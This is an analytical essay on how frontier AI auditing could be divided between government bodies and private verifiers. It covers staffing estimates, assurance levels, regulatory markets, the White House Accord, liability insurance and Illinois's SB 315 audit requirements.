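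The method also doesn't settle how critical AI is. Stein and colleagues averaged all their factors, including some that don't measure criticality, into a score from 1 to 3. Company accounts scored 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. People can therefore use the method to justify a mostly private system if they think AI's risks are modest, or a mostly public one if they fear a catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 make the low end of AI's range harder to defend.

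### How many officials would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction like the United States may need hundreds of public staff to audit AI. They counted the officials who do comparable work in the American cases, then scaled the numbers to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Field | Public staff on this work | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
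|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

These estimates could easily be far off. The nuclear estimate scales up about 40 people from a market worth well under $1 billion, so a small error in either number changes the result by hundreds of people. The accounting estimate counts two officials who deal with the board and budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) but leaves out the PCAOB's own staff, who inspect the auditors, so it greatly understates the staff needed to supervise a private market. Scaling by revenue is doubtful in any case, since a company can double its sales without needing twice as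 many audits.

Stein and colleagues also asked people with experience of AI auditing how much work each task would require within one to three years if the risks were high. From eleven replies, they estimated that documenting how a company manages the quality of its work would take one to three people two to eight weeks. They estimated that four kinds of demanding model test would each take 10 to 100 people a month: attacks on the model by weapons specialists, tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies such as deception, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society.

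These replies allow a check that doesn't depend on revenue. If six developers each released two major models a year, running all four tests on every model would take 40 to 400 full-time staff. Most of that range is more than a small office could manage.

### The case for mostly private audits

Brundage and colleagues favour a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They argue that most governments adapt too slowly to keep pace with new models and struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists. They also worry about concentrating power in governments, which will already regulate AI, enforce the rules and make national security policy. Private audits would spread control among institutions that fail in different ways.

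They don't want government to withdraw. It would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits.

Their four levels of assurance describe how much an audit can prove:

- Level 1 takes a few weeks to a few months and largely relies on what the company says. An auditor might conclude that a short test found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.
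- Level 2 takes months. The auditor gets gray-box access, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests, and so can catch carelessness but probably not sophisticated fraud.
- Level 3 lasts for years and gives auditors white-box access and the authority to examine anything in the company.
- Level 4 is continuous and should hold up even if the company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

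They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

The two proposals differ most clearly over who should see inside the models. Stein and colleagues want a public body directly involved when the risks are critical, whereas Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors this access from level 2 of their scale upwards. The proposals are more alike at the higher levels. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditors, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. At level 4, Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably necessary. A private auditor working under these conditions would be similar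 to the government-appointed auditor whom Stein and colleagues would also accept for critical work.

Private auditors in the Gujarat experiment became much more honest under similar terms, which suggests that the terms matter more than whether the auditor is a public body. A government without its own testers could likewise choose, pay and check private testers.

There is also disagreement about whether to divide audits by type at all. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the company as a whole. For example, a developer might protect its public service well but leave its model files exposed, so that a thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards. If a government tests the model and a private firm audits security, both could report accurately without anyone noticing that a weakness in one area undermines the other. If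 audits are divided, someone therefore needs to read all the results together.

### Who could do the work now?

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models before release, says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk. He is probably right about clearances, at least for most of these organisations. His claim about capacity is less convincing, because the American government is short of capacity too.

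The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that its budget was the same in each of the two previous fiscal years. At $200,000 per person, including overheads, this would pay for 50 staff and leave nothing for computing power. It could instead pay for about ten level 2 audits. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to give the center $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. That would pay for about 500 people at the same rate, which fits the estimate of hundreds.

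*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements support testing in classified settings. Few private evaluators have had comparable access. But the center gets its access by agreement, so it depends on developers' cooperation much as private evaluators do.

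The center's independence from politics looks weaker than its technical work. In April the White House removed a new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and money. A White House official also said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leadership closer to where decisions are made, according to a report relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials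 to move to White House*.

The center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's restrictions took the model offline, but Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision. That was a problem, because part of the case for a public evaluator is that other parts of government can act on what it finds.

The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can build more capacity than the American center has. It has more than three times the center's staff and six to eight times its funding, depending on whether one uses Transformer's or the Associated Press's comparison. It also works with other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center.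 The developers write these documents, and some American findings may be classified, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, it weakens the argument that governments can't attract the necessary expertise. The British institute's success is weaker evidence of whether other governments would pay for a similar one.

Private evaluators have enough people for some demanding work but probably not for all of it. Apollo has six people and four months to examine OpenAI, or 24 person-months. That is within the 10 to 100 person-months Stein and colleagues estimated for a test of tendencies such as deception, though Apollo has to cover four claims. Examining six developers at once would take 36 people, and deception is only one of the risks. Hiring them would be difficult. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that government struggles to recruit testers who could easily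 earn more in the private sector. A nonprofit evaluator that competes with AI developers for staff has much the same problem.

A weakness of private evaluators is that they depend on developers for access and, in some cases such as Accenture's, for payment. The Associated Press notes that developers can also stop using them.

Private evaluators, then, usually depend on the developer, and the American center depends on the administration, either of which may not want bad news. This supports Brundage and colleagues' argument for spreading the work, because the White House can't silence METR as easily as it can the center, and a developer that drops METR can't abolish the center. It doesn't support giving the most dangerous tests to auditors whom the developer selects.

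Some bodies outside government could also do checks that require security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the secret threshold for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. An outside assessor could catch the agency's mistakes while cleared officials kept the final decision. This would add time and cost, but it answers Gottheimer's objection better than waiting for every evaluator to get clearance.

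### Matching tasks to bodies

The table applies these arguments to five tasks. The third column is a judgement about which body should lead, though the other could still contribute.

| Task | Access needed | Better-placed body | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified weapons and cyber tests | Models without safeguards, secret threat information, cleared staff | Public evaluator, with federally funded centers as a second opinion | Whether the agency that sets the threshold should also apply it |
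| Model capability tests | Ordinary access for benchmarks, deeper access for harder tests | Private evaluators for benchmarks, public or government-appointed testers for critical risks | Whether auditors whom developers select should get deep access |
| Security audits | Computer systems, buildings, staff | Private auditors, with government help on threats from foreign states | How much secret threat information private auditors need |
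| Governance audits | Internal documents, records of decisions, interviews | Private auditors under public supervision | Who should choose and pay the auditor |
| Incident investigation | Original logs, internal messages, testimony | Public enforcer with private technical help | Whether an investigation that the developer controls is enough |

Model capability tests are the hardest to assign because the category is so broad. Officials have little reason to run a benchmark of general knowledge, which involves no secrets. They have more reason to test whether a model can break into a power station, even if the tester uses only black-box access. For such tests, the danger of the result is a better guide to who should run them than the type of access. Stein and colleagues' method allows for this because it includes sensitive information as a factor, but a rule based only on black-, gray- and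 white-box access would not.

Neither paper clearly assigns incident investigation to private auditors or government. Stein and colleagues focus on audits of governance, security and models, and Brundage and colleagues would have a serious incident trigger an audit, but don't treat investigation as a separate task. The main argument for a public enforcer is that it can compel a developer to hand over records. After an incident, a developer has a strong reason to control which records an invited investigator sees, but it can't simply ignore a subpoena. An enforcer may not understand the logs, though, and a private evaluator that knows the developer's systems could help interpret them. That evaluator shouldn't have approved the safeguards that failed, because it would then be investigating its own work.

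### When each body leaves a task to the other

Dividing the work, unlike duplicating it, creates a risk that each body will leave a task to the other. Suppose a government evaluator tests a model before release and a private auditor examines the developer's governance. A month later, the developer gives the model access to users' email accounts. The evaluator assumes the auditor handles changes after release, and the auditor assumes the government handles anything about the model's behaviour, so neither tests whether the model can now do more damage.

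Both bodies can behave sensibly and still leave this gap. Suppose a test is worth running for either body only if there is at least a 30% chance that nobody else is running it. If each puts that chance at 20%, neither runs the test, and each is 80% confident that someone else is running it. This is harder to notice than the crowding out in the earlier models, because the number of inspections doesn't fall and no team shrinks. BaFin and the private panel that examined Wirecard's accounts had a version of this problem when they disagreed about which of them should act on suspected fraud.

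Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, sees an "unclear mission for government evaluators" if the largest AI companies are also encouraged to hire outside evaluators or build their own systems. Government and private evaluators could easily leave tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to each other because there is no agreed method for them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, and that checking only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way.

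Secrecy makes the problem worse. The American center no longer publishes its assessments, so a private auditor may not know whether the center has tested a particular model for help with biological weapons. The auditor may assume it has, because governments are supposed to do this kind of test. The center could correct such mistakes without revealing any findings by telling auditors which versions of which models it tested, for which risks and when. Auditors could in turn tell the center what they left out. If neither has tested for a risk, the center should have to test for it or explain publicly why not.

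## Can private verifiers replace a government regulator?

One way to stop public and private testers from leaving work to each other is to give nearly all of it to one side. Several scholars and policy groups would give it to private bodies, which would test AI developers and write many of the detailed rules. Government would then supervise a few private bodies instead of the developers. Every version keeps a role for government, but some give it far more to do than others.

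### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026) set out the most developed version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets*, having first proposed it in 2019. Gillian Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

They argue that AI regulation has two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies can't turn a broad aim, such as making AI safe, into precise requirements fast enough to keep up with the technology. Governments therefore tend to leave the details to companies and industry standards bodies. This creates a democratic deficit, because private organisations make choices about values without having to answer to voters.

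Standards for steam boilers and for AI bias illustrate the difference between technical choices and choices about values. In 1836, the private Franklin Institute developed standards for steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats and killed people. Everybody wanted to prevent explosions, so the public lost little by leaving the design rules to engineers. In 2021, the International Organization for Standardization published a report on measuring bias in AI systems. People disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination, and in the rest of the economy regulators, judges and juries settle such disputes.

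Hadfield and Clark's remedy for both deficits has four steps:

1. Government chooses the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Government licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve these outcomes.
3. Every company in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, though it can choose which one and can switch. The regulator writes requirements, monitors the company and, if government authorises it, collects fines.
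4. Government keeps measuring the outcomes. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the licence of a regulator that falls short.

In one example, the government wants to stop people from using AI models to make biological weapons. It announces when it will start licensing companies that do red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and sets a deadline for developers to hire one. A group of experts judges each applicant against a general principle, roughly that its work should justify high confidence that attackers can't use a model to get better at producing dangerous toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means. They keep evaluating the licensed companies and add more specific requirements or numbers as they learn.

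Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they wouldn't compete on safety, because to keep its licence each would have to achieve the outcomes the government requires.

### Why a market might do better than an agency

The best argument for this scheme is that it could attract private investment in controlling AI. Companies spend billions making AI more capable because they expect to profit. If every developer had to buy regulatory services, somebody could also profit from inventing better ways to control AI. Engineers might leave developers to start regulatory companies, and investors could back several methods at once without knowing which would work. Hadfield and Clark doubt that a government agency could do the same even if it hired excellent engineers, because public employment doesn't give them the incentives or support to develop new technology.

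Government would also have fewer organisations to watch. Hadfield and Clark imagine a field with 1,000 AI companies and five or ten private regulators. A government agency could visit each company only rarely, but it could examine every private regulator in depth and compare their results. Private regulators would also have a reason to expose a rival that won customers by cheating.

Private regulators could work across borders more easily than national agencies. Suppose one regulator checks facial recognition systems by auditing their training data, and another by testing their results. Each country could license the regulators whose methods it trusted, and a company could pick one licensed in every country where it wanted to sell. The company would face fewer separate inspections, and no government would have to adopt another's rules.

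Governments' technical deficit may be smaller than this case assumes, because China has turned broad rules into precise tests fairly quickly. Under a standard that followed its 2023 rules on generative AI, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge China's speed but note that nobody knows how the standard affects the quality and cost of AI systems. A determined attacker could also still get prohibited answers from a model that passes the test. So governments can write technical rules, but writing rules that make AI safer is harder.

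### Versions that developers can decline

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, calls his version "private governance". In his 2025 proposal, government authorises and oversees private bodies that certify developers. Participation is voluntary, and developers that take part gain protection from some tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that Ball likens private governance to bank supervision and that Fathom, a nonprofit, turned it into model legislation.

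*What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, explains how Fathom's model of independent verification organizations (IVOs) works. Government defines outcomes, for example on child safety or biological risk, and several IVOs compete for licences to verify each one. The IVOs design and run the tests. Government can withdraw an IVO's licence if the IVO's plan proves misleading, its methods become obsolete, or it loses its independence.

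Joining is usually voluntary here too, although a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire IVOs. The legal reward for joining differs between bills. An Ohio bill would give verified developers a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise. California's SB 813, as AI Frontiers describes it, would have shielded verified developers from tort liability.

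Courts can more easily correct a verifier's mistake under a presumption than under a shield, but a presumption also gives developers less reason to join. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages and verification would halve that. It will join if verification costs less than $5 million a year, including the cost of any product delays. A developer that expects to pay only $2 million will join if verification costs less than $1 million. The offer therefore appeals most to the developers that expect to pay the most in damages, which is useful if verification is strict and harmful if it is lenient. Hadfield and Clark's proposal avoids this problem by making participation compulsory.

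Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would also have more power over developers. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that Fathom's IVOs, unlike these regulators, cut off their own revenue whenever they impose a meaningful penalty, such as refusing to certify a developer.

### The White House Accord

The version with the smallest public role is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's new term for AI. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

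- Each company monitors its models during training and use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that break into other systems.
- A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the findings of both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

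Only the third layer requires an outside organisation, which the company chooses. The accord names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalty for breaking it. It has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. The companies keep most of the first three of the five oversight functions, and nobody is assigned to check the auditors.

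The administration remains informally involved. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes that companies can hire auditors without government licences, because this is flexible and avoids the well-known pitfalls of licensing. For example, a government that dislikes a verifier's findings could threaten its licence. The White House's treatment of its own testing center suggests that this is plausible. But if auditors don't need licences, nobody can disqualify a lenient one.

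Cato also relays an argument that the FTC can enforce the accord. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might punish one that publicly promised an outside audit and never had it. It can demand documents, so it wouldn't have to wait for the company to publish anything. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel documents and executives' testimony in its current investigation of AI companies.

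This argument works best for the simplest promises. The FTC could easily prove that a company hadn't hired an auditor, but would struggle to prove that its controls weren't "robust" because, as Cato notes, it is unclear who decides what that means. A company that hires a lenient auditor and gets a clean report has arguably kept its promise. A company whose board committee misses its first deadline has arguably kept its promise too, since the companies said in December only that they "will aim" to have the committees meet by 31 January. A new developer that never signed the accord has made no promise for the FTC to enforce. Strict enforcement would also give companies' lawyers a good reason to make the next promises vaguer.

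Cato itself worries about the lack of limits on the government. The accord doesn't define what officials may do to a company that falls short, so the executive branch could choose its own sanctions, perhaps including export controls like those it used on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government may therefore have a large and unpredictable role, even though the accord gives it a small one.

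| Version | Must developers take part? | What they gain by taking part | What government keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Compliance with a legal duty | Setting outcomes, licensing and auditing private regulators, protecting competition |
| Ball's private governance | No | Protection from some lawsuits over misuse | Authorising and overseeing the private bodies |
| Fathom's IVOs | Usually not | A presumption of care or a liability shield, depending on the bill | Setting outcomes, granting and withdrawing licences, liability law |
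| White House Accord | No | No formal legal benefit | Its general powers, such as those against deception |

A system can rely on private auditors without letting them replace the government regulator. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes a system in which approved independent auditors would examine every frontier model, but each model would also need a government licence. In regulatory markets, by contrast, the government licenses private regulators and needn't approve individual models.

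### Competing for the developer's business

Under most of these proposals, AI developers would choose and pay their verifiers. Scholl compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid the agencies to rate them. If an employee of one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl expects IVOs to respond the same way, by enforcing the legal minimum and competing to be quick and cheap.

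Hadfield and Clark treat the same rating agencies as a warning, but they blame the law for shielding the agencies from liability for their errors and the government for having no formal oversight of them. Private regulators under their scheme would face regular checks and could lose their licences. This is a fair reply to Scholl's point that the rating agencies had government certification too, because certification does little if nobody examines the work. Still, the power to withdraw a licence is not enough if the government rarely looks for reasons to use it. Gujarat's pollution board could decertify auditors, and that alone didn't keep them honest.

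If government assigned verifiers at random, developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Although random assignment would end competition for customers, verifiers could still compete for pay, as the Gujarat auditors did when the most accurate of them earned more. Government could pay verifiers more for finding flaws that others missed, or assign them more developers. But it would then be choosing the verifiers and judging their work, so the private system would replace less of what a public agency does.

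Customers are unlikely to keep verifiers strict. Scholl observes that people who buy a building often want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people.

### Would government really withdraw a licence?

A verifier with many clients has more reason to fear losing its licence than one with few. Suppose all clients pay the same, and one threatens to leave unless the verifier overlooks a problem. With 100 clients, the verifier loses 1% of its income by refusing. If it gives in and the government withdraws its licence, it loses all of its income. Refusing is therefore the better choice if the chance of losing the licence is more than 1%. With two clients, refusing costs the verifier half its income, so the chance would have to be more than 50%.

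A field with 1,000 companies and ten regulators resembles the first case, while one with six frontier developers and three verifiers resembles the second. The threat is therefore weakest at the frontier, the part of the AI industry where people worry most about a disaster.

Delay further weakens the threat of losing a licence. Suppose the government would take ten years to act, about as long as the rating agencies' penalties took, and the verifier discounts future income at 10% a year. Losing both clients in ten years would then cost the verifier only 77% as much as losing one now, so it would give in even if it were certain to lose its licence eventually.

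The government may also hesitate to carry out its threat to withdraw a licence. Withdrawing one of the three would leave two developers without a verifier and give each remaining verifier 50% more work. If developers couldn't release models in the meantime, they would press the government to relent. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen, Enron's accountants, suffered more because its clients left, but a developer that wants leniency has little reason to leave a lenient verifier.

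Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers can't easily sustain a competitive market of regulators. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, and they would let government suspend a licence or attach conditions to it. Threats to suspend or restrict a licence are more believable than threats to revoke it, because they don't permanently remove a verifier that the industry needs. A government could, for instance, bar a careless verifier from taking new clients for a year.

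### What government would still have to know

Private verification might reduce the number of experts that government needs, but government will still need some. Hadfield and Clark accept that officials must have enough technical knowledge to judge private regulators, and that recruiting such people will remain difficult. They cite the FAA's underfunded oversight of Boeing as an example of what can go wrong. Officials who stop testing models themselves may also lose the ability to recognise a bad test.

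The need for expertise is greater when disasters are rare. If self-driving cars under one regulator have 20% more accidents than those under another, the government can probably see the difference within a year. But suppose a careful AI verifier keeps the annual chance of a catastrophe at each client to 1 in 1,000, and a careless one lets it rise to 1 in 100. If the careless verifier has two clients, it still has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, in which case its record will look as good as the careful verifier's.

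In a regulatory market for catastrophic risks, the government has to judge a private verifier's methods as well as its results. That requires much of the technical knowledge that governments supposedly lack, so the technical deficit recurs when the government oversees verifiers. This is the most serious problem with such markets.

Defenders can reply that judging a handful of verifiers takes fewer people than testing every model. Officials could also test the verifiers instead of waiting for a disaster. Hadfield and Clark suggest, in an example about drones, that government could stress-test a private regulator's procedures by trying to break into the systems it oversees. For AI, government could give every verifier a model with a hidden flaw and record which of them found it. A verifier might be good at finding planted flaws and still miss natural ones, but the results would be much better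 evidence than a few years without a disaster. The government would also need officials or trusted contractors who can plant realistic flaws.

### Where private governance has worked

Fathom does not claim that private governance can work alone. Hadfield and Freedman looked at railways, financial markets and the internet, and found that private bodies handled technical coordination well but needed government for the rest. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Private fire codes have force because state fire marshals adopt them into law. Hadfield and Freedman think only government can legitimize choices about values, set rules that bind every company, decide who is liable for harm, and license the verifiers.

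Their example of ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet names, is out of date. They write that it acts under delegation from the US government, but the government gave up that role in 2016 and ICANN has run the system since. A private body can therefore sometimes manage without a public supervisor. It probably helps that network operators all benefit from using the same system of names. But an AI developer that skips an expensive safety test saves money, at least until something goes wrong, so private bodies overseeing AI can't count on the same willingness to follow the rules.

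Hadfield and Freedman also warn that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules. The White House Accord could have this effect. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the accord appears to move in the opposite direction from a June order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. But the signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time. If Congress did so, the accord would have been a step toward public regulation.

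### Insurance instead of verifiers

AI Frontiers favors requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk can lose money, whereas a lenient verifier may earn another fee. The insurer would therefore have reason to hire careful evaluators and charge reckless developers more. Developers would still pay for the evaluations through their premiums, but they wouldn't choose the evaluators.

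Insurance should work best for harms that are common enough for insurers to learn from past claims. A catastrophe is much harder to price. Suppose one would cost $100 billion, and experts' estimates of its annual probability range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The annual premium that covers the expected loss is then between $10 million and $1 billion. Competition would push insurers towards the low end, and an insurer that charged far too little could profit for many years before anyone discovered the mistake.

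An insurer also can't lose more than it has. If its capital is $10 billion, a disaster that costs $100 billion and one that costs $1 trillion are equally bad for it, so it has no financial reason to take extra care to prevent the larger one. The government could promise to pay whatever the insurer can't, but taxpayers would then bear the part of the risk that most needs controlling.

Mandatory insurance still needs government to enforce the requirement and make sure that insurers can pay. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for which harms. They see insurance as a support for verification, with lower premiums for verified developers. The two could also be combined by having the insurer choose the licensed verifier.

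### When replacement could work

Private verifiers could take over most of an agency's rule-writing and inspections in a field where harms are frequent enough to measure and there are enough companies to keep several verifiers in business. Self-driving cars and the use of AI in banking come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Participation would have to be compulsory, or careless companies could stay out. A bad result would also have to carry consequences, which it did not under New York's hiring law.

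Government would need the staff to recheck part of the verifiers' work and penalties it was willing to use. Other verifiers would need enough spare capacity to take on the clients of one that lost its licence. A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss its verifier for being strict. If a developer ignored its verifier, a public body would still have to be able to stop or punish the developer, since a private body's authority comes only from a contract and any powers the state has delegated to it.

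Frontier AI doesn't meet these conditions yet. It has few developers, its worst possible harms are too rare to count, and officials have little basis for telling good verifiers from bad ones. Private bodies could still write many of the detailed tests, and a country without a capable agency might sensibly use them for more. But for catastrophic risks, a government with no testers or enforcers of its own would have to trust that the verifiers were competent. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that regulatory markets can't make up for a government's unwillingness to regulate.

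## How do laws and bills divide the work?

Lawmakers have mostly declined to hand oversight to private verifiers. Illinois, California and the European Union have kept a public enforcer and added private auditors or evaluators, while New York relies on public enforcement alone. The first three differ mainly in who receives the findings. In Illinois the state receives a redacted version, in California only the developer receives them, and in the EU the AI Office should receive much of their content.

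The table compares the rules that governments have adopted. Some of them don't apply until 2027 or later.

| Rules | Who audits | Who appoints and pays | What they examine | Who gets the report | What the enforcer can do | Legal benefit of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditor, no licence needed | Developer | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework and with disclosure duties | Developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | Seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None |
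| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditor or designated IVO, if the developer wants one | Developer | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Developer | Suspend or deregister the auditor; enforce a separate law against the developer | A court may take the audit into account |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody has to | – | – | – | Seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None |
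| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts appointed for it | European Commission | The model's risks and the developer's compliance | Commission | Order changes, restrict or recall the model, fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Independent external evaluators, with two exemptions | Developer | The model's most serious risks | Developer, then AI Office | The same as under the AI Act | Following the Code helps to show compliance with the Act |

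### Illinois requires an audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the Californian and New York laws, and parts of the EU's, generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois took the same approach in July 2026 but also required an audit, which DLA Piper (2026) identifies as the main difference from the Californian and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of the other two states.

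The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets duties for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains these duties.

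Under Section 10, the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The section doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. If a developer promises in its framework to spend two days testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the developer ran the test, not whether two days were enough. This is a governance audit, the kind of work that Stein and colleagues would leave to private firms. Auditing developers against their own promises also gives them a reason to write vague frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break.

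One part of Section 10 could broaden the audit. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. If a developer has published a claim that its model gives no real help to someone building a weapon, an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section arguably has to ask what evidence the developer had. An auditor could also read the duty narrowly and do less.

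Section 15, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, is outside the scope of the audit. The auditor therefore has to check that the developer has a procedure for incidents, but not that it reported every incident it should have. This omission is strange because an auditor with access to the logs is well placed to find an unreported incident. Anthropic found its own three incidents by searching old records. The omission may be a drafting error, since another part of the Act would accept a federal law in place of the state's only if the federal law required audits of incident reporting.

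### Who chooses the Illinois auditor?

The developer hires and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer can decline to rehire an auditor it considers too strict.

As written, these safeguards are weaker in some ways than the ones that failed in Gujarat before the reform. Gujarat required auditors to be certified and rotated, but Illinois requires neither, and nobody back-checks the audits there. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI doesn't have such standards yet. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

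Illinois does better than Gujarat at making audits public. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must then publish a copy, so rival auditors and researchers can criticise bad work. This could matter a good deal in a small field where auditors know one another.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions have good security reasons, though they would make a back-check difficult because a second auditor might find few notes to check. The developer has to keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The Act doesn't require anyone to keep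 the auditor's working papers.

### From the audit to the attorney general

Once the auditor hands over its report, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may redact that version too.

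The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some. The Act doesn't specify how they would do so. A subpoena is the obvious way, but the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing.

Redacting some of an auditor's findings can stop an enforcer from acting on any of them. In the chain model, the enforcer acts only if it learns of more than 40% of violations. Suppose auditors find half of all violations and redactions hide a quarter of those findings. The enforcer then learns of 37.5% and does nothing. Real attorneys general don't have such a sharp threshold, but they do have other cases, and they can easily put aside a report that is missing its most important page.

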